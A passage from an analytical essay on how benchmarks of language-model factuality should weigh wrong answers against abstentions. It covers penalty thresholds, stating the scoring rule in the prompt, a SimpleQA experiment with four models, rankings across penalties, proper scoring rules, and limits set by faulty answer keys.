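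### How far the subject determines the penalty

The penalties in the worked examples range from 0.1 to about 100, which supports the argument that no single value can reflect the harm from errors in medicine, coding and trivia. A model that is 60% confident should offer the well-tested patch and answer a curious reader's trivia question, but it should leave a question about a drug dose to the pharmacist.

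Much of this difference comes from the assumptions about later checks and alternatives to the model's answer, and a change in these can reverse the order of the subjects:

| Question and setting | L | t |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dose; later checks miss 1 wrong dose in 10 | 100 | 99% |
| Drug dose; later checks miss 1 wrong dose in 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| Patch; tests miss every wrong patch | 10 | 91% |
| Patch; tests catch every wrong patch | 0.1 | 9% |
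| Trivia; a curious reader | 0.5 | 33% |
| Trivia; an early $1,000 clue in *Jeopardy!* | 0.77 | 44% |

A question about a drug dose that will pass through very reliable checks needs a lower penalty than one about a code patch that nobody will test. The penalty of 1 that Jackson and colleagues apply to health questions would suit the dose question if later checks missed only about one wrong dose in a thousand. The label "medicine" or "coding" is therefore not enough to set a penalty, and the harm from a wrong answer also varies among questions within each subject. The benchmark's author has to describe who is asking, what that person does without an answer, and how many errors someone catches in time.

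These descriptions rely on estimates that others can dispute, which is the main weakness of setting penalties by task. An error in the estimate matters more for some tasks than for others. If a wrong dose that reaches the patient costs $50,000 instead of $5,000, the threshold rises only from 99% to 99.9%, so the model should change few of its decisions. But if tests miss 10% of wrong patches instead of 1%, the threshold for a patch rises from 17% to 52%, and the model should withhold many patches it would otherwise have offered.

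Two high penalties can produce very different scores even when they lead to nearly the same decisions. An author who sets the penalty by task should therefore publish the assumed values of R, N and W with the score, so that a hospital with better checks or a more expensive alternative can substitute its own.

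## The case for telling the model the penalty

Publishing the assumptions behind a penalty helps people who read the scores, but the model taking the test is usually given only the question. If the penalty is 100 for a question about a drug dose and 0.5 for a trivia question, the model has to guess both numbers. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the scoring rule into the question instead. They call a question *open rubric* if the test-taker is told how errors and abstentions affect the score, and *closed rubric* if not.

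Their argument starts from the usefulness, u(c, r), of a reply r to a question c, which depends on who is asking and why. A benchmark replaces this usefulness with a score, sₜ(c, r), which on the credit scale is 1 for a right answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Under a closed rubric, the benchmark's author has to assume that u(c, r) = sₜ(c, r), which means that one threshold suits everyone who might ask c. Under an open rubric, the author adds the rule to the question, creating a new question, cₜ, and assumes only that u(cₜ, r) = sₜ(cₜ, r). Someone who asks for an answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right has described what would be useful to them, so a score that rewards the model for following that request is easier to defend.

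### One rule in two wordings

A benchmark author can state a 75% confidence threshold in two ways. On the penalty scale, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. On the credit scale, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0. A model that is 70% sure should abstain on both scales.

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggested thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The 2 is a mistake. The formula L = t/(1 − t) gives a penalty of 3 for a 75% threshold, and the *Nature* article uses 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%, so a model that is 70% sure would gain 0.1 points on average by answering, when it should abstain at a threshold of 75%. The preprint also reverses the condition for abstaining in one sentence, where the ideal model declines when its chance of being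 right is above the threshold rather than below it.

The preprint's sample instruction states both the threshold and the penalty, so the model doesn't have to derive one from the other. For a threshold of 0%, the instruction is to give a best guess, as in an exam. This is more definite than the usual advice to avoid errors. Wei and colleagues, for example, described the ideal model as one that doesn't answer a SimpleQA question when it is not confident of the answer, but "not confident" could mean less than 50% sure or less than 95% sure.

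### Why the number can be arbitrary

Kalai and colleagues write that a penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm of an error. They consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, and they expect that developers would struggle to agree on the right thresholds. Students would likewise call an exam unfair if it deducted an unspecified amount for errors, so exams with deductions state them in advance, as several Indian entrance exams and the American AMC mathematics contests have done. If the instructions state the penalty, the scoring is objective even if the benchmark's author picked the number at random.

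Most earlier studies that used penalties to study hallucinations did not mention the penalty in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues name Wu and colleagues (2025), who told models the penalty, as a notable exception.

Stating the penalty also removes a tradeoff. Suppose a model with accurate confidence faces 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 70% sure on another 30 and 20% sure on the last 30. Its average total depends on which questions it answers:

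| Questions the model answers | Right | Wrong | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −250 |
| The 70 it is at least 70% sure of | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | −40 |
| The 40 it is 95% sure of | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 20 |

Each row has the highest score at one of the three penalties. A model that is not told the penalty has to use the same row at all three, so at some penalties it will score lower than a model that answers more or fewer questions. A model that is told the penalty can answer every question at a penalty of 0, 70 at a penalty of 1 and 40 at a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. An author can check for it without asking the model to state its confidence as a number, by comparing the shares of right and wrong answers at different thresholds.

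The proposal is mainly about existing benchmarks. Most of these reward guessing, so Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few new tests is not enough. A benchmark such as SWE-bench could adopt an open rubric without any new questions. The benchmark's author would add an instruction to submit a software patch only if the model is more than 75% confident that the patch is correct.

### The experiment with four models

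Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would change a developer's decision about the two-answer safeguard. With this safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. In February 2026, they ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions.

Each model first answered every question twice with no scoring rule in the prompt, so the researchers could score the same answers at any penalty. They then added a line stating the credit for abstaining and collected two new answers per question at thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The score without the safeguard is the average score of the two answers that the safeguard compares, so a lucky or unlucky pair affects the scores both with and without it.

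At a stated penalty of 0, the safeguard had the model pick the better of its two answers when they disagreed instead of abstaining, because the model was supposed to guess every time.

The table gives the average score per question, first without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Not told, L = 0 | Not told, L = 1 | Told, L = 0 | Told, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
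| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Without a stated rule, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models. With a stated rule, it raised all four scores at each penalty (0, 1, 3 and 9). Every difference in the table is statistically significant. A developer who used an open rubric would therefore keep the safeguard at any of these penalties.

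The sources differ on which OpenAI model was tested. The article names GPT-5, but a mirrored copy of the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2. Both give the same total cost of $2,778.56. The result doesn't depend on which model it was, because the safeguard had the same effect on the other three models.

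### How much comes from telling the model

The break-even penalties calculated earlier imply that a penalty of 1 favors the safeguard for all four models, even if the prompt doesn't mention the penalty. A benchmark author who only wants to encourage such safeguards could therefore deduct a point for each error and leave the prompt unchanged.

At a penalty of 0, telling the model the penalty removes the conflict between accuracy and the safeguard. But the safeguard also takes a different form there, and the gain is only 1 or 2 points per hundred questions. To get it, the developer pays for two answers and a comparison instead of one answer. Kalai and colleagues did not adjust the scores for cost, and a developer could reasonably decide the gain is not worth the expense.

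Telling models the rule also changed their scores without the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when it was told the rule, about as much as it gained from the safeguard when it wasn't told. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was free to guess, and its gap behind Grok 4 shrank from 12 points to 3. Much of the original gap evidently came from questions that Claude Opus 4.5 had declined to answer but could sometimes get right.

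The same thing happened with the pair of OpenAI models that illustrated the problem with accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked both to make their best guess:

| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

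With an open rubric, GPT-5-mini moves from 4.6 points behind o4-mini to 1.6 points ahead. Both models answered nearly every question under that rubric, so the comparison is a better measure of what they know, and GPT-5-mini's tendency to abstain no longer lowers its score. This supports the view that a benchmark meant to measure knowledge should ask for an answer to every question.

### What the results leave undecided

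The experiment measures which methods a scoring scheme encourages, not which penalty is right. The safeguard raised scores at stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, so the results don't help anyone choose between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 9 for a particular use. A hospital and an online shop could both conclude that the safeguard is worth having, but each would still need to work out its own threshold.

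The experiment is also narrower than the proposal. Kalai and colleagues chose a simple safeguard, used each provider's default settings and tested only short factual questions. On SWE-bench, a model would have to estimate whether a long piece of code passes tests that it may not have seen, and an open rubric might have less effect there.

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by replying "I don't know" to every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative total means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, even though the rule rewarded answering only above 75% confidence. A model that had accurate confidence estimates and followed the rule would gain on average from every answer it gave. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly overconfident. But the same scores could also come from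 models that have accurate confidence estimates but do not act on the stated penalty.

SimpleQA probably makes these scores worse, because its questions were selected for difficulty, which favors those with a plausible wrong answer. A model could be overconfident on them and still be well calibrated on everyday questions. Faulty reference answers also matter more as the penalty grows, because a good answer marked as wrong loses the 1 point it would have earned and incurs the penalty. If this happened on all of the roughly 3% of SimpleQA questions that are faulty, the average score would fall by 0.12 points at a penalty of 3 and by 0.30 points at a penalty of 9. Haas and colleagues later improved the answer key, so their version is better suited to testing high penalties.

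### Users rarely state a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use, because people who ask a chatbot a question rarely say how confident it should be. A model could follow every stated threshold and still guess whenever a prompt doesn't state one.

Testing models with a stated rule can hide a large difference between them. When told to guess, the two smaller models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, have almost the same error rate. Without a rule, as most users would use them, o4-mini gets more than three times as many questions wrong as GPT-5-mini. Someone choosing between them for a public chatbot would learn more from the closed rubric, provided that it recorded errors and abstentions separately.

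Kalai and colleagues reply that current models treat every prompt as an exam because nearly every benchmark rewards guessing. A stated rule would let a model guess in tests that ask for it and hold back elsewhere, as people do. GPT-5-mini already behaves roughly like this. It declined most questions when given no rule and very few when told to guess. But o4-mini guessed in both settings, so a model does not necessarily learn the distinction. A benchmark that states a rule would still need a second run to test how a model behaves without one.

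Some users ask a model to answer only when it is confident, but don't give a confidence threshold. For the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. No reasonable threshold would have justified all three answers, since at most one could be right, so the missing threshold was not the main problem in this case.

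Businesses can state a confidence threshold more easily than individual users can. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes a system message, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's question. Kalai and colleagues suggest the system message as one place for a benchmark's scoring rule, and a company could put its own threshold there. The hospital in the drug-dose example could ask for answers only above 99% confidence, and a benchmark score at a stated penalty of 99 would then be directly relevant to its choice of model.

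### Following a number and judging the stakes

A model can follow a stated threshold without being able to judge how much certainty a question requires. Suppose a test sets the same 75% threshold for a question about a maximum drug dose and a question about an obscure acronym. A model gets the best possible average score by applying that threshold to both. In a hospital, the same model would have to determine without help that the dose requires far more certainty. An open rubric supplies the threshold, so it cannot test whether the model can make that judgment itself.

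Testing the two skills separately, however, makes errors easier to diagnose. To decide whether to answer the nurse, a model has to estimate both its chance of being right and the harm of being wrong. If it answers without being told the penalty and gets the dose wrong, the researcher can't tell which estimate was at fault. Giving it the threshold means it no longer has to estimate the harm. The four models' negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 suggest that they would often make bad decisions about high-stakes questions even if they judged the stakes correctly.

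An author who states the penalty still has to choose which values to test. An arbitrary value is fair to the models in that all of them are told it, but readers will use the score to choose between models, and the ranking can depend on the penalty. GPT-5 and Grok 4, for example, swap places between stated penalties of 0 and 1. Publishing only the open-rubric score at a penalty of 1 involves the same choice as publishing the net score.

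An open rubric, unlike a closed one, also requires new answers for each penalty value tested. With two answers per question and five versions of the prompt, the experiment needed 43,260 answers from each model.

### Hidden penalties that fit the context

Kalai and colleagues describe an alternative that would test whether a model can judge the stakes. The benchmark would keep its rubric closed but give each question a penalty that suits its context. A question about an elevator's capacity would carry a high penalty and one about an acronym a low penalty, and the model would have to infer the difference. A model that guessed on both questions or declined both would score worse than one that was more careful about the elevator.

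They do not pursue this because comparing different harms is difficult, and the worked examples for medicine and coding show the same difficulty. The penalty for a wrong dose fell from about 100 to about 1 when later checks missed one error in 1,000 instead of one in 10. If an author scores the question with a hidden penalty of 100, a model that answers at 80% confidence because it assumes reliable checks loses points for an assumption that differs from the author's but is still reasonable.

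An author could make the hidden penalty fairer by describing the setting in the question without giving the number. For example, the author might write that a nurse is about to give the dose, that nobody will check it again and that a pharmacist is available by phone. The model would then have the facts to judge the stakes, but it would still have to decide how certain to be before answering.

The same question could appear in a second version, with a student who is revising for a quiz and will see the answer key afterward. A model that adjusts to the stakes should abstain at least as often for the nurse as for the student. To check this, the author only needs to know which situation calls for the higher penalty, and few people would dispute that. But the comparison can't show whether the model abstains often enough in either case, because that again requires a numerical penalty.

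## The case for reporting scores across a range of penalties

A benchmark's author can let readers choose the penalty by publishing the shares of right, wrong and missing answers. A hospital can then calculate scores with a penalty of 100, and a quiz fan with a penalty of 0.5.

Kalai and colleagues also favor testing across a range of penalties, but they want to see whether a model adjusts to a stated penalty. A reader who only wants to apply their own penalty needs just one set of answers, collected under a closed rubric (with no penalty stated in the prompt).

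### Why the score is a straight line

Let c be the share of questions a model gets right and w the share it gets wrong. Its score at penalty L is

S(L) = c − Lw.

The reader's choice of L doesn't change a model's answers, so the model's score plotted against L is a straight line. The line starts at the model's accuracy, c, when L is 0 and falls by w for each point of penalty. It reaches zero at L = c/w, and at any higher penalty a system that never answers scores better.

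A score changes linearly with the penalty, so scores at any two penalties contain the same information as the shares of right and wrong answers. For example, the paper by do Rosario and colleagues gives each retrieval product a "volume" score at a penalty of 0 and a "quality" score at a penalty of 4. The share of wrong answers is a quarter of the difference between the two, and a reader can use it to work out the score at any other penalty.

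Two models tie where their lines cross. Setting c₁ − Lw₁ equal to c₂ − Lw₂ and solving for L gives

L* = (c₁ − c₂)/(w₁ − w₂).

L*, the penalty at which two models' scores are equal, is positive only if the model with more right answers also has more wrong ones. In that case, the reader only has to decide whether their own penalty is above or below L*, because each model's score plotted against the penalty is a straight line, and two straight lines cross at most once. If the model with more right answers has fewer wrong ones, it leads at every penalty, and the reader doesn't need to know their own penalty.

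The penalty has no upper limit, which makes it awkward to plot. The threshold runs only from 0% to 100%, so one chart can cover every possible penalty. Terven and colleagues write the score on this scale as accuracy minus t times *coverage*, where t is the threshold and coverage is the share of questions the model answers. This is also a straight line, running from the model's accuracy at a threshold of 0% to minus its error share at 100%. Two models tie at the threshold equal to the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in answers given. Per hundred SimpleQA questions, o4-mini answers 60.6 more than GPT-5-mini and gets 4.6 more right, so the two tie at a threshold of 7.6%.

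### Where models change places

The first three pairs in the table are models from 2025, and the fourth comes from the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience. The model with more right answers is listed first in each pair. Most of the figures used for the last three rows are rounded, so those ties are approximate.

| Pair and benchmark | Right | Wrong | Tie at L | Tie at t | Score per 100 questions at the tie |
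|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 20.6% and 16.0% | 76.8% and 20.8% | 0.08 | 8% | 14 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, SimpleQA | 49% and 37% | 44% and 30% | 0.86 | 46% | 11 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku, AA-Omniscience at launch | 36% and 16% | 31% and 22% | 2.1 | 68% | −31 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% and 59% | 22% and 5% | 0.54 | 35% | 56 |

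In the first row, a reader would prefer o4-mini only if they considered errors almost harmless. Errors do more harm than that in almost any plausible use, so readers can settle the comparison from the published shares without agreeing on a penalty.

The second row shows part of a larger change in the ranking of the four models in Kalai and colleagues' safeguard experiment. Without the safeguard or a stated rule, Claude Opus 4.5 is last at a penalty of 0. It passes Grok 4 at a penalty of about 0.7 and GPT-5 at about 0.86. At a penalty of 1 it is second, but its lead over GPT-5 is only 0.02 points per question, which could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro stays first throughout because it gave by far the most right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than Claude Opus 4.5.

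The tie in the third row is at a score far below zero. Above a penalty of 2.1, Claude 4.5 Haiku ranks higher than Claude 4.1 Opus, but a reader with such a penalty shouldn't use either model for questions this hard. Based on the figures Jackson and colleagues published, Haiku scores worse than always abstaining once the penalty exceeds about 0.73, and Opus does once it exceeds about 1.15. A ranked list without the scores would hide this, because it would show Haiku moving up when its score is only falling more slowly than Opus's as the penalty rises.

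The two newer models have equal scores at a penalty where both are still well above zero. Calculations from the v1.1 results published by Artificial Analysis put Claude Fable 5.1 above zero up to a penalty of about 3.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon up to about 13. Fable 5.1 is therefore the better choice at a penalty of 0.3, while only Gemini 4 Carbon is worth using at a penalty of 5, where Fable 5.1 scores below zero. On a drug-dose question with a penalty of 100, both would do worse than giving no answer if they performed as they do on this benchmark.

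### Readers who can change the prompt

The shares of right and wrong answers from a single run describe one way of using a model, and a reader may use it differently. Someone with a penalty of 0.05 would choose o4-mini based on the first row of the table. But when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, slightly better on both counts than o4-mini without a rule. GPT-5-mini scores the same with and without the instruction at a penalty of about 0.10. A reader who controls the prompt can therefore get a higher score by telling it to guess below that penalty and leaving the instruction out above it. GPT-5-mini then scores higher than o4-mini at every penalty, including 0.08, where the two tied without the instruction.

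Each prompt, safeguard or confidence cut-off gives a model a different line, and the highest line at a given penalty shows the best score the model can reach. The earlier example of a model with accurate confidence had three lines: 65 right and 35 wrong if it answers all 100 questions, 59 right and 11 wrong if it answers 70, and 38 right and 2 wrong if it answers 40. The first two lines cross at a penalty of 6/24 = 0.25, and the last two cross at 21/9, or about 2.33. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds of 20% and 70%, which are the model's confidence levels on the two groups of questions it drops.

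A model that followed a stated penalty perfectly would switch from one line to the next at these points. Its scores would form a curve that gets flatter as the penalty rises, and two scores would no longer be enough to calculate the rest. An author who states the penalty in the prompt therefore has to test each penalty value that readers care about.

### An average over penalties is still a choice

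If a model's answers are the same at every penalty, averaging its scores across penalties is equivalent to picking one penalty. The score is linear in the penalty L, so the average of several scores equals the score at the average penalty. Kalai and colleagues used penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, which average 3.25, so a plain average of the scores ranks models exactly as a single penalty of 3.25 does.

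The result also depends on the scale. The same four penalties correspond to thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which average 53.75%. An author who averages on the threshold scale therefore ranks models as a penalty of 0.5375/0.4625, or about 1.16, does. Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku tie at 2.1, between these two values, so the scale decides which one wins:

| Average over the same four thresholds | Claude 4.1 Opus | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Equivalent single penalty |
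|---|---|---|---|
| On the penalty scale | −65 | −55 | 3.25 |
| On the threshold scale | −0.1 | −4.3 | 1.16 |

Averaging scores on the threshold scale over all thresholds from 0% to 100% gives (c − w)/2, half the net score. Defenders of a penalty of 1 could cite this result if they treat all thresholds as equally likely, but their argument would depend on using the threshold scale. On the penalty scale, the same average has no finite value for any model that makes errors.

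When a model states a confidence with each answer, the benchmark's author can count an answer as given only if its confidence is above a threshold. The author can then compute a score at every threshold. A weighted average of these scores is a *proper scoring rule*, a score that a model maximizes on average by stating its true probability of being right. Conversely, proper scoring rules are weighted averages of such threshold scores, as *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes, citing Schervish (1989) and Ehm and colleagues (2016).

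The best-known example is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model states confidence q, so that it counts as answering at every threshold below q. Adding up its points on the threshold scale (1 − t if right, −t if wrong) over the thresholds from 0 to q, with equal weights, gives

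- q − q²/2 for a right answer, and
- −q²/2 for a wrong answer.

If we subtract half a point from the score for a right answer, right answers score −(1 − q)²/2 and wrong answers score −q²/2. These are half the Brier score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. The half point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so subtracting it doesn't change what confidence a model should state. Using the Brier score therefore gives every threshold the same weight, from the 9% that suits a well-tested patch to the 99% that suits a drug dose.

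If every threshold instead gets equal weight on the penalty scale, a right answer earns q and a wrong one scores q + ln(1 − q), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Stated confidence | Wrong answer, equal weights on the threshold scale | Wrong answer, equal weights on the penalty scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.13 | −0.19 |
| 80% | −0.32 | −0.81 |
| 99% | −0.49 | −3.62 |

Both rules reward honest confidence, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a wrong answer given with near certainty. Which rule is right depends on how many readers would set high penalties, not on the mathematics.

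### Hand's objection to summary measures

A single number can also implicitly apply different penalties to different models. In *Measuring classifier performance* (2009), the statistician David Hand showed this for the area under the ROC curve, a common measure of how well a medical test or a credit model separates two groups. If users set their thresholds to minimize losses, this measure is an average of those losses over a range of values for the relative harm of the two kinds of error. The weights in the average depend on the scores that the test or model produces. Two tests for the same disease can therefore be judged under different assumptions about the harm of a missed case, although that harm depends on the disease and its treatment. Hand proposed fixing the weights in advance and using them for every test.

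SimpleQA's F-score has the same flaw, because its confidence threshold rises with the model's own score. A model with an F-score of 30% gains from guessing when its confidence is above 15%, while a model with a score of 80% gains only above 40%. These thresholds imply wrong-answer penalties of about 0.18 and 0.67. As a model improves, the score penalizes its errors as if they were more harmful, although the users and the questions haven't changed.

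A newer example is Artificial Analysis' general index, which ranks models by overall capability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index no longer uses the net score. It gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10%, and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so the implied penalty depends on the model. For Gemini 4 Carbon, replacing one abstention per hundred questions with a wrong answer lowers the index by about 0.12 points, and replacing it with a right answer raises the index by about 0.09, which implies a penalty of about 1.4.

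On rounded figures, the formula oddly gives Claude Fable 5.1 no credit for replacing an abstention with a right answer. Of the roughly 32 questions per hundred that the model does not get right, it answers about 22 wrongly. Turning one abstention into a right answer would add 0.10 points to the index through accuracy. But it would also raise the hallucination rate from 22/32 to 22/31, which would subtract about 0.11 points.

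### Certainty-based marking

Medical schools have tried to combine several penalties in one exam. Tony Gardner-Medwin developed *certainty-based marking* for medical students at University College London. Students answer each question and choose one of three certainty levels, which sets the marks:

| Certainty level | Right | Wrong | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Below 67% |
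| 2 | 2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | Above 80% |

The boundaries follow from the marks. At confidence p, level 1 earns p on average, level 2 earns 2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2, and level 3 earns 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6. Levels 1 and 2 are equal at p = 2/3, and levels 2 and 3 are equal at p = 0.8.

A student's total under this scheme is the sum of three threshold scores: one with a penalty of 0 on all answers, one with a penalty of 2 on answers marked level 2 or 3, and one with a penalty of 4 on answers marked level 3. This is because moving from level 1 to level 2 adds 1 mark for a right answer and takes away 2 for a wrong one, and moving from level 2 to level 3 adds 1 and takes away 4.

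Suppose a student answers 100 questions and gets 47 of 50 right at level 3, 14 of 20 at level 2 and 12 of 30 at level 1. The marks for those levels are 123, 16 and 12, for a total of 151. The three threshold scores are 73, 61 − 18 = 43 and 47 − 12 = 35, which also add up to 151.

A benchmark could use the same scheme with one set of answers if the model stated a certainty level with each answer. The scheme would show how a model behaves at three penalties and would give credit for knowledge that a cautious model normally withholds. But the total depends on using penalties of 0, 2 and 4 with equal weights, and it doesn't help a reader whose penalty is 100. Publishing the three scores separately would at least let that reader see how often the model was wrong at its highest certainty level.

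### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, proposes a single score based on all the probabilities a model assigns. It applies to multiple-choice questions with "I don't know" as an extra option. If p_c is the probability on the right option, P_W the total on the wrong options and p_idk the probability on "I don't know", the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

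DCS = (l_c × p_c − l_w × P_W) × (1 − p_idk).

The weights l_c and l_w are both 1 by default. Burns compares two models that each put 40% of their probability on the right option, which is their top choice. The first puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99, or about −0.19. The second puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know", and scores (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61, or about 0.12. Accuracy would count both as right, but DCS gives the second a higher score because it put less probability on wrong options and more on "I don't know".

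Burns adapted 12 existing benchmarks and tested six models. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero. The best model scored 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, with 67.8% accuracy.

The score still contains a penalty, because the threshold for answering is l_w/(l_c + l_w), or 50% with the default weights. Burns suggests l_c = 1 and l_w = 3 for a threshold of 75%, but the formal definition requires l_c to be at least as large as l_w, which would limit the threshold to at most 50%.

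DCS also rewards a model for overstating its confidence. A model that is 80% sure of an answer earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average if it puts all its probability on that answer. If it puts 80% on the answer and 20% on "I don't know", the average falls to 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.38. The best policy is to put everything on the answer when confidence is above 50% and everything on "I don't know" when it is below, which is the same choice that a penalty of 1 rewards. Burns distinguishes DCS from proper scoring rules, which are meant to elicit accurate probabilities. DCS adds information about where a model's doubt lies if the model has not been optimized for it, but developers who aim for a high DCS face the same 50% threshold as under the net score.

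### Faulty answer keys limit the penalty

Readers can't choose any penalty they like, because the benchmark's reference answers contain mistakes. Suppose a share e of the reference answers is wrong and a perfect model gives the true answer to every question. The grader marks 1 − e of its answers right and e wrong, so its score is (1 − e) − Le. This is negative when

L > (1 − e)/e,

which is the same as a threshold above 1 − e. Beyond that point, a model that knows everything scores worse than one that says nothing.

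| Share of wrong keys | Penalty at which a perfect model scores zero | Threshold | Perfect model's score at L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 0.90 |
| 3% | 32 | 97% | 0.70 |
| 6.5% | 14 | 93.5% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 0 |

The 3% row matches Wei and colleagues' estimate of the share of faulty questions in SimpleQA. The 6.5% row is close to an estimate for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many school and professional subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. Both estimates include unclear questions as well as ones with wrong answer keys, so the true limits may be somewhat higher.

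Grading mistakes lower the limit further. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* compared three graders' marks against hand-checked labels on 240 replies. The main model grader agreed with the labels on 97.1% of replies, a second model grader on 95.4% and a fixed matching rule on 83.8%. If every disagreement were a right answer marked wrong, a perfect model would score zero at a penalty of about 33 with the main grader and about 5 with the matching rule. Some disagreements were probably of other kinds, but a benchmark with a high penalty needs an accurate grader as well as an accurate answer key.

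Rankings can go wrong well before this limit. Suppose one model correctly answers a question whose answer key is wrong, and another repeats the key's mistake, perhaps because it and the question's author relied on the same faulty web page. At a penalty of 9, the first model loses 9 points and the second gains 1. If this happened on 3% of the questions, the more accurate model would score an average of 0.30 points per question below the other model, and 0.27 below a model that abstained on those questions.

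The drug-dose example needs a penalty of about 100. At that penalty, a perfect model can score above zero only if the benchmark has fewer than one wrong answer in its key per 101 questions, and the key's error rate must be far lower for the scores to separate two good models. Reporting a range of penalties does not remove this limit, but an author who knows the key's error rate can end the chart where the scores stop being meaningful.

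### Leaderboards that need one number

A leaderboard can report a range and still put models in order, which answers the usual complaint about reporting one. It can sort by the score at one penalty and print the shares of right and wrong answers beside it, so that a reader with a different penalty can sort the list again. The 86 models in AA-Omniscience v1.1 form 3,655 pairs, and each pair can tie, and so switch order, at no more than one penalty. But a reader who knows their own penalty needs only one sorted list.

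Publishers can also report how much the ranking of models depends on their scoring. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents hold back from actions they shouldn't take, does this for a scoring decision other than the wrong-answer penalty. Its headline score fails agents that correctly take no action but say nothing about it, because silence gives the user nothing to act on. *AgentAbstain* also scored all 17 models with half credit and with full credit for silence. The ranking was fairly stable with half credit, with a rank correlation of 0.958 to the headline ranking (1 means identical), but the correlation fell to 0.809 with full credit. Kimi K2.5, which stayed silent in 37.6% of the cases where it should have abstained, benefited most from full credit, gaining 24.1 percentage points.

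The complaint is stronger for developers than for readers. A developer comparing hundreds of training runs can't inspect a chart for each and has to decide which version to keep when two lines cross. Many readers will also have no penalty in mind and will take the default order as the result. Publishing the shares only postpones the choice of a penalty for both groups.

A range also lets a company advertise the penalty at which its own model comes first. For AA-Omniscience v1.1, Google could quote the net score and Anthropic could quote accuracy, and each could truthfully claim to lead the other. If the models' shares of right and wrong answers are public, a customer can find the penalty at which the order changes and judge whether the right penalty for their own use is above or below it.

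## What is lost when one penalty serves every subject

A customer may ask the same model about drug doses, code and trivia, and need a different penalty for each, but a benchmark with a single score can apply only one. Whether this matters depends on how much is lost by using one penalty for every subject, and on whether anyone knows the harm of errors in each subject well enough to set better penalties.

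### The loss from the wrong threshold

Let t be the right confidence threshold for a subject and s the threshold a model uses, and assume the model's confidence is accurate. The two thresholds lead to different decisions only when the model's confidence lies between them. In that range, the model gives answers it should withhold if s is below t, and withholds answers it should give if s is above t. On the credit and threshold scales, answering at confidence p scores p − t more than abstaining, so each wrong decision loses |p − t|.

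Suppose the model's confidence is evenly spread from 0 to 1, so that one question in ten falls between 0% and 10%, one in ten between 10% and 20%, and so on. The share of questions with a wrong decision is then the gap between s and t, and the average loss on each of them is half the gap. Over all questions, the average loss is

(t − s)²/2.

Dividing by 1 − t converts this to the penalty scale, where a right answer earns 1 point:

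(t − s)²/(2(1 − t)).

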